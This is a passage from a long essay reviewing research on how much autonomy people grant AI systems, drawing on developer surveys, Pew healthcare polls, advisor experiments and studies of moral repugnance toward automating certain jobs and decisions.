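| Irreversible action | 2% | $500 | 100% | $8.00 | Yes |
| Irreversible action with a small loss | 2% | $20 | 100% | $0.32 | No |
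| Irreversible action by a more reliable agent | 0.2% | $500 | 100% | $0.80 | No |
| Mostly reversible action, but people notice only half the errors in time | 2% | $500 | 52.5% | $4.20 | Yes |

The third row may explain why people would let an agent make a harmless phone call that they can't take back. In the last row, someone can recover 95 percent of the loss if they notice the error in time, but they notice it in time in only half of cases, so they recover 47.5 percent on average. An undo button is therefore much less useful when an agent works unseen, because people may not notice its mistakes in time to undo them.

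The model has no separate term for visibility, but visibility can affect two of its other terms. An embarrassing email does more harm when a client reads it, and a correction repairs only part of the damage. Visibility can also help, because a colleague who sees a wrong meeting time may point it out before anyone misses the meeting.

Under the model, making an action easier to undo could also be an alternative to asking for approval. An agent could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, or move files to the trash instead of deleting them. Yan suggests a similar countdown during which users could cancel an action. For the $500 mistake, reducing the unrecoverable share from 100 to 5 percent would remove the need for approval, even if the agent became no more accurate. How many interruptions this would prevent depends on how many of an agent's actions would otherwise be irreversible.

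In this model, high stakes can justify adding a reviewer, but never replacing a more accurate advisor with a less accurate one, as some of the students in Wolfsburg did. Approving an action that turns out to be correct also has no value in the model. Yet the students who used OpenClaw often thought the email was good and still wanted to see it before it was sent. A long record of good emails should eventually reassure students who were only worried about mistakes, but those who wanted to decide for themselves what a professor reads under their name would still object.

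## Advice, action and the final decision

Eighteen of the 20 students who used OpenClaw to email a professor wanted to see the message before it was sent. A preview would have let the AI write the email and the student decide whether to send it. Many people seem to want an AI to do the work and a person to decide whether to use it.

### Five levels of autonomy

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale adapted from one that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995. The table applies the scale to a customer who asks an online shop for a refund.

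| Level | Who decides | Who acts | The refund request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Person | Person | An employee reads the request, decides and writes the reply. |
| 2. Decision support | Person | Person | The AI finds the relevant policy and suggests a refund. The employee decides and writes the reply. |
| 3. Consensual | Person | AI and person | The AI writes the reply and prepares the refund. Nothing goes out until the employee approves it. |
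| 4. Monitored | AI, unless the person objects | AI | The AI sends the reply and the money unless the employee stops it. |
| 5. Full automation | AI | AI | The AI sends the reply and the money without involving the employee. |

Choudhuri and colleagues single out two steps on this scale. At the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, the AI moves from advising to producing the work. At the decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4, human approval becomes optional. Levels 2 and 3 are both advisory, because nothing takes effect until a person decides. The Human Agency Scale, which ranks tasks by how much human involvement they need, doesn't separate producing the work from deciding what happens to it.

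Level 4 differs from level 5 only if the person has time to object. An employee can stop a refund that the shop holds for an hour, but not an email that the AI sends at once. OpenClaw therefore handled email at level 5 in practice, even though the students were sitting in front of the agent and most of them wanted level 3.

### What software developers accept

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed professional software developers at Microsoft. For each kind of work they did, developers wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models from different companies sorted the answers into levels using fixed rules, and a majority vote among the models set the final level. Each answer received the highest level the developer seemed to accept for that task. This gave 1,535 coded answers from 448 developers.

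The highest level developers accepted was level 3 or lower in 74 percent of the answers, level 4 in 10 percent and level 5 in 16 percent. The median was level 3, at which AI produces the work but the developer must approve it.

These percentages are inexact because nobody asked the developers to choose a level. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models, but this only shows that people and models interpreted the answers similarly, and the answers may leave things out. One developer imagined a manager specifying what to test "and AI handles it", which counted as full automation, although the developer never said that nobody would look at the results. Such omissions might explain why level 5 was more common than level 4, since people rarely write that they want to be able to object. About 8 percent of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers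 counted them at the lower one. Counting them all at the higher one would reduce the 74 percent to no lower than 66 percent, so there would still be a majority for required approval.

The kind of work made a large difference to how much autonomy developers would accept. Choudhuri and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of accepting more autonomy for each kind of work with the odds for writing and fixing code. The last column converts these into percentages for a developer with an even chance of accepting a given level of autonomy for code.

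| Kind of work | Median level | Odds ratio | Chance, if 50% for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | 3 | 1.67 | 63% |
| Writing and fixing code | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (not significant) | 44% |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Mentoring, learning, documentation and communication | 2 | 0.33 | 25% |

Developers were most willing to hand over testing and security scans to AI. A missed bug can be serious, but an extra automatic test rarely does harm, and checking is already part of the work. In design and planning they preferred suggestions, and some said a mistake at that stage can derail a whole project. This fits the idea that people keep control of decisions that are hard to reverse. They most firmly refused to hand over mentoring, for reasons that had little to do with errors, with one developer saying that relationships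 are important.

The setting limits how far these results apply to other people. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and encourages its staff to use them, and the survey excluded developers with no AI experience. Choudhuri and colleagues reasonably argue that this makes the remaining refusals more convincing, but it also means the 26 percent who would let AI decide may be a high figure even for programmers. Of the 8,000 developers who received the survey, 1,193 responded, and the researchers dropped 412 who had written nothing substantial. People with strong views on AI are probably overrepresented among the 448 who remained.

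### Accountability, identity and mental demand

Developers also rated how valuable each task was, how much they identified with it, how accountable they felt for the result and how much mental effort it took. The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each of these ratings and in each of three developer traits. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

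| | Letting AI produce the work | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the task | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Task identity | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Accountability | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Mental demand | 0.97 | 1.20* |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 | 1.29* |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 | 1.46* |
| Experience in software | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work. One explained that approving a change to the code "puts my name on it". The right to approve AI's work may not be enough for such a developer, who would still have to answer for decisions they didn't make and may not fully understand. Writing the code themselves is one way to make sure they understand it.

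Developers who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI go ahead without their approval. The link between identifying with a task and letting AI produce the work was weaker and not significant. Developers were more willing to let AI make the decision on tasks that took a lot of mental effort. One developer loved coding but wrote that "there is simply too much work".

Someone who lets an AI act without their approval because they are exhausted hasn't necessarily come to trust it, and might take the decision back if they had fewer tasks. Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that developers often learn the judgment they need to supervise AI by doing demanding work, so handing that work over to save effort may leave them less able to judge the AI's work later.

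The effects are small. For a developer with an even chance of crossing the boundary, a one-standard-deviation increase in accountability reduces the chance of letting AI produce the work to about 45 percent. The same increase in task identity reduces the chance of letting AI decide to about 44 percent, while the same increase in demand raises it to about 55 percent. It is also uncertain whether the two boundaries have different causes. Accountability has a significant effect only on letting AI produce the work, but its odds ratios are 0.82 (95% CI 0.70 to 0.98) for that boundary and 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) for letting AI decide. These intervals overlap so much that accountability may affect both boundaries equally. The same is true of task identity. In a model of all five levels together, task identity was the only one of the four ratings with a significant effect.

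Differences between people were much larger. The ratings, the traits and the kind of work together explained about 7 percent of the variation in accepted levels. Allowing for each developer's general tendency raised this to 49 percent. Some developers therefore seem to grant AI more autonomy across most of their work, for reasons the survey didn't capture. Writing style may explain part of this difference, because someone who writes briefly will leave out conditions in every answer.

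### Human review in healthcare

Unlike developers, who decide about their own work, patients mostly depend on other people's decisions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents said whether they were open to AI doing it alone, were open to AI doing it with a final human review, or did not want AI involved at all. They accepted AI most for translation and least for insurance claims.

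| Task | AI alone | AI with human review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Deciding insurance claims | 5% | about 37% | 46% |

The 37 percent is a rough estimate from the shares of White, Hispanic, Black and Asian adults who would accept AI in some role (40, 45, 39 and 65 percent). A solid majority also supported using AI for scheduling. About half or more would accept AI analyzing scans and lab tests or explaining the results if a human reviewed its work. Few wanted AI to make diagnoses alone.

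People are more likely to want human review for some tasks than others. Of the people open to AI translation, one in three would accept it without review, compared with about one in eight of those open to AI in insurance claims. A patient whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim may have to go without treatment while they appeal. A wrong translation can also do serious harm, but the patient or doctor may notice that an answer makes no sense and ask again.

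A final human review of translation could be difficult to provide during a live conversation, because a bilingual colleague who was available to check the translation could usually interpret instead. Written instructions are easier to review, because someone can check them before the patient goes home. Some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of written instructions, or may have chosen human review because it sounds sensible, without considering who would do it.

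Even with human review, nearly half of people oppose AI in insurance claims. One explanation is that the reviewer would normally work for the insurer, and the patient would gain no influence over the decision. At least half of the people surveyed had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25 percent for doctors, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). If distrust of insurers is the problem, review by an insurer's employee won't do much to solve it. People might respond better to a reviewer whom the insurer doesn't pay, though the survey didn't offer that choice.

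A doctor's involvement doesn't reassure most people either. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30 percent said they would be comfortable. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Longoni and colleagues, in which resistance disappeared when an AI only supported a human provider's decision. But "used" could mean that the doctor asks AI for a second opinion or that the doctor does whatever it recommends. The survey left people to imagine the division of labor, which the experiment had made clear. Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, concludes that patients are uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and insurance claims even with human involvement. But on insurance claims, people were almost evenly split between those who would accept some AI and those who want none.

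Young adults were keener than older ones on household robots but, unexpectedly, less comfortable with their doctor using AI. Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) to the Pew survey shows that 68 percent of people under 30 were uncomfortable with this, compared with 57 percent of those aged 65 and over. General familiarity with technology does not seem to make people comfortable with AI in medicine. Income had a stronger effect, in the expected direction. Yam and colleagues found that 86 percent of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59 percent of lower-income adults. Richer patients may find it easier to see another doctor or pay for the medicine themselves if something goes wrong, but the survey did not cover this.

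### Whom people would ask and whom they would let act

The Pew survey can't show whether someone would take an AI's advice on a matter and still refuse to let it act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 121 people in the United States and Britain. It also examined whether people care more about an AI's conclusions or its reasons.

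Participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each one. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the replies might be as follows:

- The fully aligned advisor recommends the party, because being there shows that you care.
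- The decision-aligned advisor also recommends the party, but because turning up is good for your reputation.
- The reason-aligned advisor recommends staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask, they picked the reason-aligned one 40 percent of the time, the fully aligned one 31 percent and the decision-aligned one 29 percent. They seem to have liked hearing an advisor that shared their values argue for the other option. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values kindness might still have wanted to stay home, and advice meant to oppose their preference would then have matched it.

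Participants then considered new tasks, this time with the option to reject every advisor. They did so in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, 27 percent of choices about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent of choices about who could act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, which included apologizing to someone, giving to charity and screening job candidates, so the rise of 26 percentage points between them (95% CI 20 to 32) reflects the AI's role and not the task. The drafting figure is harder to compare because it came from different tasks, in which participants replied to friends who wanted advice.

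The earlier preference for the reason-aligned advisor also disappeared when participants chose an advisor to act for them. They chose the three advisors about equally often, a shift of 13 percentage points from the reason-aligned advisor to the fully aligned one compared with the first part of the experiment. This shift makes sense if people enjoy disagreement from an advisor they can ignore but not from one that acts for them. However, participants had not seen how any of the advisors would handle the new tasks, so many may have picked almost at random.

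Participants refused to let any advisor act in more than a third of cases, even though one that matched both their values and their presumed decisions was always available. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing a person's values isn't enough to earn permission to act for them. Still, participants would let an AI act in 62 percent of choices, even though the tasks included resolving a conflict with someone close to them. This is far more than the 26 percent of developers' answers that let AI decide. The participants' choices were hypothetical, though, and a menu of three named advisors may have made choosing one seem normal.

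Of the 121 participants, 28 refused to let an advisor act in any of the six tasks. By a rough calculation, they made about 60 percent of all the refusals, while the other 93 refused only about one time in five. The average refusal rate therefore combines people who decide case by case with people who won't let an AI act for them in any of these situations. With only six tasks, we can't tell whether the second group would also refuse something trivial, such as renewing a library book.

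### Why control raises acceptance

People can accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject if they keep some control over it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 study, participants couldn't adjust the model's forecasts. The same researchers' 2018 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes giving people this control as one of the main ways to reduce their reluctance.

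Letting people adjust a forecast can make it worse, since the algorithm is often more accurate than they are. But a limit on the adjustment also limits the damage:

error of the adjusted forecast ≤ error of the algorithm + largest adjustment allowed

Suppose a manager's own sales forecasts are wrong by 15 units on average and the algorithm's by 10. If the manager can change each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 2 units, the average error can't exceed 12, even if every change is in the wrong direction, which is still better than the manager's 15. A company would therefore gain from allowing small adjustments if they persuade managers to use an algorithm they would otherwise ignore, but would probably lose a little accuracy with managers who would have used it anyway.

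A small amount of control might be persuasive for several reasons. People may want to use information the algorithm lacks, such as the fact that a customer is about to close down. They may also want the result to feel like their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjusting a prediction can create a sense of ownership, and Wei and colleagues found something similar for AI-assisted work that people had revised. Someone who has to answer for a forecast may also find it easier to defend if they have considered and changed it than if they merely passed it on.

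People can also have control earlier, by choosing which algorithm to use. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), this can make users more satisfied and lead them to make fewer changes afterwards. Users don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. Choosing a model may be a better use of human judgment than making small corrections to every forecast, because rejecting a badly unsuitable model prevents large errors.

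### Real influence or a feeling of it

If slight adjustments are enough to win people over, they might only want to feel involved. In the sales example, the limit on adjustments protects accuracy but also keeps the manager from correcting large errors. When the algorithm is wrong by 40 units, a manager who can change the forecast by 2 will still be wrong by at least 38. Someone who wanted control mainly to prevent disasters should find such limited control almost useless.

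But people may accept a small adjustment for other reasons. They might not realize how little it can change, or they might be happy with the algorithm's forecasts overall and only want to correct details. Forecasting experiments also involve small sums of money, and someone who accepts a token adjustment there might demand a real right of refusal over an operation or a mortgage.

Outside the laboratory, many people feel they have little influence over AI and want more. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports Pew's finding that 53 percent of Americans feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that a majority want more say over whether their providers use it. In the same survey, 56 percent wanted to know if AI was scheduling their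 appointments, and 64 percent if it was handling their prescription refills. A scheduling error is usually easy to fix, so fear of mistakes is probably not the only reason people want to know. Patients have to know that AI is being used before they can object to it, although knowing doesn't in itself give them influence.

An experiment could separate the wish to feel involved from the wish for influence by giving everyone the same slider for adjusting an AI's recommendation. For half of them, the slider would change the result as much as it appeared to, and for the other half only a tenth as much. If both groups were equally willing to use the AI, the feeling of control would be enough to win acceptance at first. The researchers would then tell participants how much their adjustments had changed the result and ask whether they wanted to continue. People who only wanted to feel involved might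 carry on, while those who wanted influence would leave or ask for a slider with more effect.

Choudhuri and colleagues describe developers who keep the right to approve an AI's work after they can no longer follow it, which makes their approval a formality. The researchers recommend making a veto require real engagement, and holding developers responsible for how they reviewed the work as well as for the finished product. Whether human reviewers catch errors is a separate question from whether people want them. But a developer who feels accountable has a practical reason to want more than a formal right to approve, because their name will be on the approval if the code fails.

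## Uses that people consider wrong in themselves

Someone who thinks that no machine should conduct a funeral has a principle-based objection. They would still object if the machine were more eloquent or if they had the right to approve its work. Unlike an objection about performance, a principle-based objection remains even if the AI does the task better and more cheaply than a person.

Researchers can distinguish objections to AI's performance from objections to using AI at all by asking about the same task twice, first with AI as it is and then with an AI that beats people at the task and costs less. If someone's answer changes from no to yes, their objection was about performance. Many patients' reluctance to use AI for skin cancer screening seems to have been about performance, because participants chose the AI once they saw it was more accurate.

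Someone who says no both times may object on principle, but they may also doubt that such an AI is possible or not know what "better" would mean. For example, a churchgoer who tries to imagine an AI that outperforms a priest might wonder what it would be better at.

### A better and cheaper AI for 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley applied this test to the American labor market in *Performance or Principle* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940. They first considered current AI, then an AI that could outperform humans at a lower cost. They gave 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*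 (2026).

The public supported automating 30 percent of occupations with current AI and 58 percent with better, cheaper AI. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's repost of a Harvard Business School article, puts support for using AI to help human workers at 94 percent with current AI and nearly 96 percent with the better AI. Most of the resistance is therefore to AI replacing people rather than helping them.

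Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable AI seems, but their figures only partly support this. At first, 70 percent of occupations lacked public support for automation. If no occupation lost support in the second round, then 28 percent of occupations gained it with the better AI and 42 percent still lacked it. So the improvement was enough for only two in five of the occupations that had lacked support.

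Moral objections don't explain all of the remaining 42 percent either. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever its benefits. People felt strong repugnance towards automating only about 12 percent of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. If these all fall within the 42 percent, there are about 30 percent of occupations that people didn't support automating even with a better AI, but didn't find strongly repugnant to automate.

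SUFE gives nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as examples of jobs that technical advances alone would not persuade people to automate. People may oppose automating reactor operators because they don't believe the AI would be as reliable as the survey asks them to imagine. They may oppose automating bakers because they care how bread is made as well as how it tastes, which Riley says is true of some products.

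The strongly repugnant occupations also seem to draw different kinds of objection. A robot that outruns every human sprinter would defeat the purpose of a race, but few people would call it immoral. A robot that raises children might seem wrong even to people who admit it would do the job well. Many of the off-limits jobs involve caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Some of them also call for personal treatment, but someone who objects on principle would still refuse an AI that provided it.

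The overall percentages are more reliable than the position of any one job. With 25 raters who are evenly split, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a job near the line could easily fall on the other side in a second survey. The percentages are also shares of occupations, not of people. Some people object to automating a job that most of the public would hand over to AI, and some would accept AI in a job where most would reject it, such as priest.

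### Decisions about life and death

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), investigated why some uses of AI seem wrong. In a series of experiments, some North American participants read that a human would make a decision and others that a machine would. Both groups rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
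|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralyzed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. People thought a machine was less entitled than a doctor to make this decision, even when the boy recovered. In another experiment, about a military drone strike, a successful outcome raised the ratings of both the officer and the machine but did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

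Bigman and Gray treat this as evidence that people aren't simply expecting worse results from machines. But one good outcome is weak evidence of ability. Someone could be glad Jason recovered and still think the machine was lucky.

Bigman and Gray propose that people object to machines making moral decisions because they think such decisions require a complete mind, and that machines can't fully think or feel. In the parole experiment, participants rated the computer at 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as planning and thinking, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. For the ability to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion, the ratings were 1.20 and 3.70. These differences statistically accounted for about 60 percent of the gap in permissibility.

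An experiment about a human officer adds support for this explanation. People thought a colonel less entitled to order a drone strike when they read that he had little capacity to think (2.71, versus 3.27 when he had a lot) or little capacity to feel (2.76, versus 3.24). But the evidence is weaker for feeling than for thinking. When the medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, its rating for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, while its rating for permissibility hardly changed. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may be unnerving. In the story where Jason recovers, only the perceived ability to think helped explain the gap.

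Two further experiments tried to reduce the aversion. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the machine alone. Another experiment came close to testing whether people object to the machine's performance or object on principle. When the doctor and the machine both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of people chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent did.

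Most people, then, objected to a machine deciding about Jason because of its performance. The 28 percent who still chose the doctor accepted a failure rate five times the machine's, so some of them probably objected on principle, though others may have doubted the figures. The result depended on people seeing the two options together. When each person rated only the doctor or only the machine, they did not rate the machine as significantly more permissible at a 95 percent success rate than at 75 percent.

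Participants in 2018 imagined a statistical computer system. People may see more of a mind in a chatbot that can discuss Jason's case, but *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* suggests that greater intelligence would help only partly. In that study, people who read that AI would be highly intelligent said they would trust it more, and expected it to be both more moral and more dangerous. They still didn't expect it to be more moral than the average human.

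### Making moral decisions and upholding moral rules

People object less to AI in moral matters when somebody else has already decided what is right. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favorably than humans at upholding existing moral rules, seemingly because they don't suspect a machine of ulterior motives. A clothing company's inspector might overlook forced labor at a cheap supplier to please the sales department and protect a bonus, but an AI would have no such motive. Its lack of human feelings, which people object to on a parole board, seems to be an advantage here.

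This may look inconsistent with Friis and Riley's results, which list fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is capable but people find its use repugnant. But besides checking records against a rule, a fraud examiner's job can include questioning suspects and deciding whether someone meant to deceive. People might welcome an AI that flags a suspicious payment but object to one that accuses the person who made it.

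University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments with 2,604 people, who were wary of moral advice from AI, especially utilitarian advice, which favors whatever produces the most good overall, even at one person's expense. They also expected AI advisors to reason this way. So some of the distrust may concern the values people think an AI has rather than its lack of a mind, and people might more readily accept an advisor with different values.

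### Five moral qualities

Friis and Riley's survey shows which jobs people want to keep human, but calling the reaction repugnance doesn't explain it. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict reactions from simpler judgments. They asked 589 Americans about 100 practices, of which 80 were uses of AI and 20 were ways of treating it, such as being rude to a voice assistant. Each person saw 12 practices and ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each practice was from 1 to 7.

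The averages ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make nuclear launch decisions to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. The five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation between these averages when the researchers left each practice out of the calculation used to predict it. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 percent, so people seem to judge AI largely, but not only, by its likely results.

For personal uses of AI, the formula is:

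acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. Take an AI robot that cares for children, including feeding them and changing diapers. Of the people who judged it, 86 percent ticked risky, 15 percent beneficial, 11 percent dishonest, 78 percent unnatural and 47 percent reducing accountability. The prediction is:

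3.90 − 0.89 + 0.41 − 0.13 − 1.24 − 0.05 ≈ 2.0

The actual average was 1.89. The match is close, though this robot was one of the 40 personal uses behind the formula.

If nobody considered the robot risky any more, the formula's prediction would rise to about 2.9, still well below the neutral point of 4. For the prediction to reach 4, the share of people who saw a benefit would also have to rise from 15 to 56 percent. A safe robot that was obviously good for children might therefore become acceptable even if most people still found it unnatural. But Friis and Riley found that people reject AI as a childcare worker even when it is better and cheaper, so they may refuse to count good robot care as a benefit. The formula compares different uses, so it can't show how opinion of a single use would change as the technology improved.

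A romantic relationship with a robot has the same average as the childcare robot, 1.89, but for different reasons. Only 42 percent of people ticked "risky", while 97 percent ticked "unnatural". Removing all the risk would raise the prediction only from 1.9 to 2.3. Better safety engineering could address some of the objections to the childcare robot but very few of the objections to a robot partner.

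These qualities probably explain a good part of people's reactions, but much less than the figure of 91.4 percent suggests. Averaging many people's ratings removes most of their disagreements, and differences between the practices accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings. People may also tick "unnatural" because they already dislike a use. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the qualities seen by people who accepted each practice with those seen by people who rejected it. These more neutral measures still predicted 46.6 percent of the variation.

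The two groups agreed fairly well about which practices were risky (correlation 0.69) and which were unnatural (0.55), but much less about which were beneficial (0.20). A company that offers proof of benefit may therefore fail to persuade opponents who don't consider the result a benefit. For example, members of a grieving family could agree that an AI version of their dead father sounds exactly like him but disagree about whether talking to it does anyone good.

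### Opponents who say that benefits would not change their minds

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked opponents of AI whether evidence would change their view. Their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, first examines moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. A 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, quotes a summary of the research that puts the number of headlines at 69,890. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, or slightly more, and their use of it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines show how journalists wrote about AI, which may differ from what their readers believed.

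The surveys give better evidence of public opinion. In representative samples of Americans, between 6 and 44 percent opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said that their view would not depend on the consequences, that a small amount of the practice was as wrong as a large amount, and that it was wrong everywhere. These answers suggest a moral conviction. If just over half of the opponents would ignore the consequences, they make up about 22 percent of Americans for the most unpopular use and 3 percent for the least unpopular.

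According to an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use studied, which was apparently chatbots.

People who condemned AI art were more likely to condemn other uses, such as legal AI, and a statistical model with a single general attitude toward AI fit the answers best. Opponents usually gave practical reasons, like errors or harm, even though most said that consequences would not change their view. The summary on Marginal Revolution concludes that someone whose reasons keep failing is probably reacting emotionally rather than reasoning.

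That conclusion goes too far, because someone can have a moral conviction and practical worries at the same time. Losing an argument about one worry doesn't make the others insincere. A general attitude could also come from something non-moral, such as distrust of technology companies, which would make all of their products look bad. And a moral conviction isn't necessarily a mistake. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, agrees that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, and asks whether it is.

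The attitude seems to last and to affect what people do. The researchers invited some participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which they would benefit from using AI. Each standard deviation increase in their earlier moralization score was associated with 42 percent less AI use. If someone with an average score used AI ten times, someone one standard deviation higher would use it about six times.

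### One general attitude and a few forbidden jobs

These results are compatible with those of Friis and Riley because the two studies compare different things. This one suggests that opponents of AI have a single moral attitude to all of it, which is a result about how people differ from each other. Friis and Riley find that the public would eventually hand over most jobs to AI and forbid only a few, which is a result about how jobs differ. Similarly, students who do well on one exam question tend to do well on others, and some questions are so hard that nearly everyone fails them.

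The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It divides the public into four groups by how readily they object to AI on principle.

| Group | Share of the public | Data entry | Legal advice | Clergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects very readily | 10% | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Objects fairly readily | 30% | Accepts | Objects | Objects |
| Objects rarely | 30% | Accepts | Accepts | Objects |
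| Never objects | 30% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Total who object** | | **10%** | **40%** | **70%** |

Anyone who objects to one use in the table also objects to all the more controversial ones, so a single attitude explains every answer. A majority objects to AI only as clergy, so the public is permissive judged by the number of jobs. But many of the 40 percent who object to AI legal advice could not be persuaded to accept it.

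The two studies also asked about different things. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues chose a few uses that many people find troubling, including art and romantic companionship. Friis and Riley covered 940 occupations across the whole labor market, most of which are more like bookkeeping than romantic companionship. Averaging across those occupations would make opposition look milder even if both studies had interviewed the same people.

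If 85 percent of a company's customers would accept an AI receptionist and 15 percent consider it wrong, the company could still use one, but improving the AI may never win over the 15 percent. The company could keep a human receptionist for them, although that would satisfy only those who object to dealing with the AI themselves, not those who think the company shouldn't replace receptionists at all.

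### Whether repugnance lasts

Skeptics can reply that people are poor judges of how firm their own principles are. It is easy to say in a survey that no evidence would change your mind, and people may feel unprincipled if they admit that it could. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, a better success rate made little difference when people rated the machine alone, but most people chose the machine when they saw its record next to the doctor's. Even those who moralized AI more in Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' study often used it when it benefited them.

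History also gives skeptics some support. Life insurance and in vitro fertilization (IVF) once seemed wrong in themselves, but became ordinary after families saw what they gained from them. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans considered life insurance a way of gambling on death and putting a price on a human life. Later, buying it became a sign of being a responsible parent. When the first IVF baby was born in 1978, critics objected that doctors were playing God. IVF is now a routine treatment in many countries.

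But these examples are selective, because they are all practices that people now accept. Most countries still forbid the sale of kidneys, although many patients die waiting for one, and the Catholic Church still opposes IVF. Repugnance can also grow. Child labor was once normal in countries where people now find it shocking. Riley warns that people may become less comfortable with automation when it happens, because they will have more at stake. Participants in the survey didn't say whether they would accept the automation of their own jobs.

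Repugnance toward a practice can fade because its opponents change their minds, or because they die and younger people never objected. In the second case, opponents who predicted they would never accept the practice would have been right, and a company could not have won them over with a better product.

Cserne, in *Economic accounts for repugnance*, explains that economists often treat repugnance as a moral preference, which people weigh against other things they want. Researchers could test this by increasing the benefit of a use of AI that people find repugnant. A large enough benefit should overcome the repugnance if this view is right, but people who rule out the use entirely should keep refusing however large the benefit becomes.

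An experiment could test this by extending Bigman and Gray's study, in which people chose between a doctor and a machine. In that study, 93 percent chose the doctor when the two were equally successful, and 28 percent did when the machine's success rate was 95 percent. The new experiment would keep the doctor's rate at 75 percent and raise the machine's in steps from 75 to nearly 100. If the share choosing the doctor kept falling towards zero, nearly all the objections would be about performance. If it leveled off at around 25 percent, a quarter of people would seem to object on a principle that accuracy can't outweigh. The researchers would also have to ask participants whether they believed the success rates, and use decisions with real consequences.

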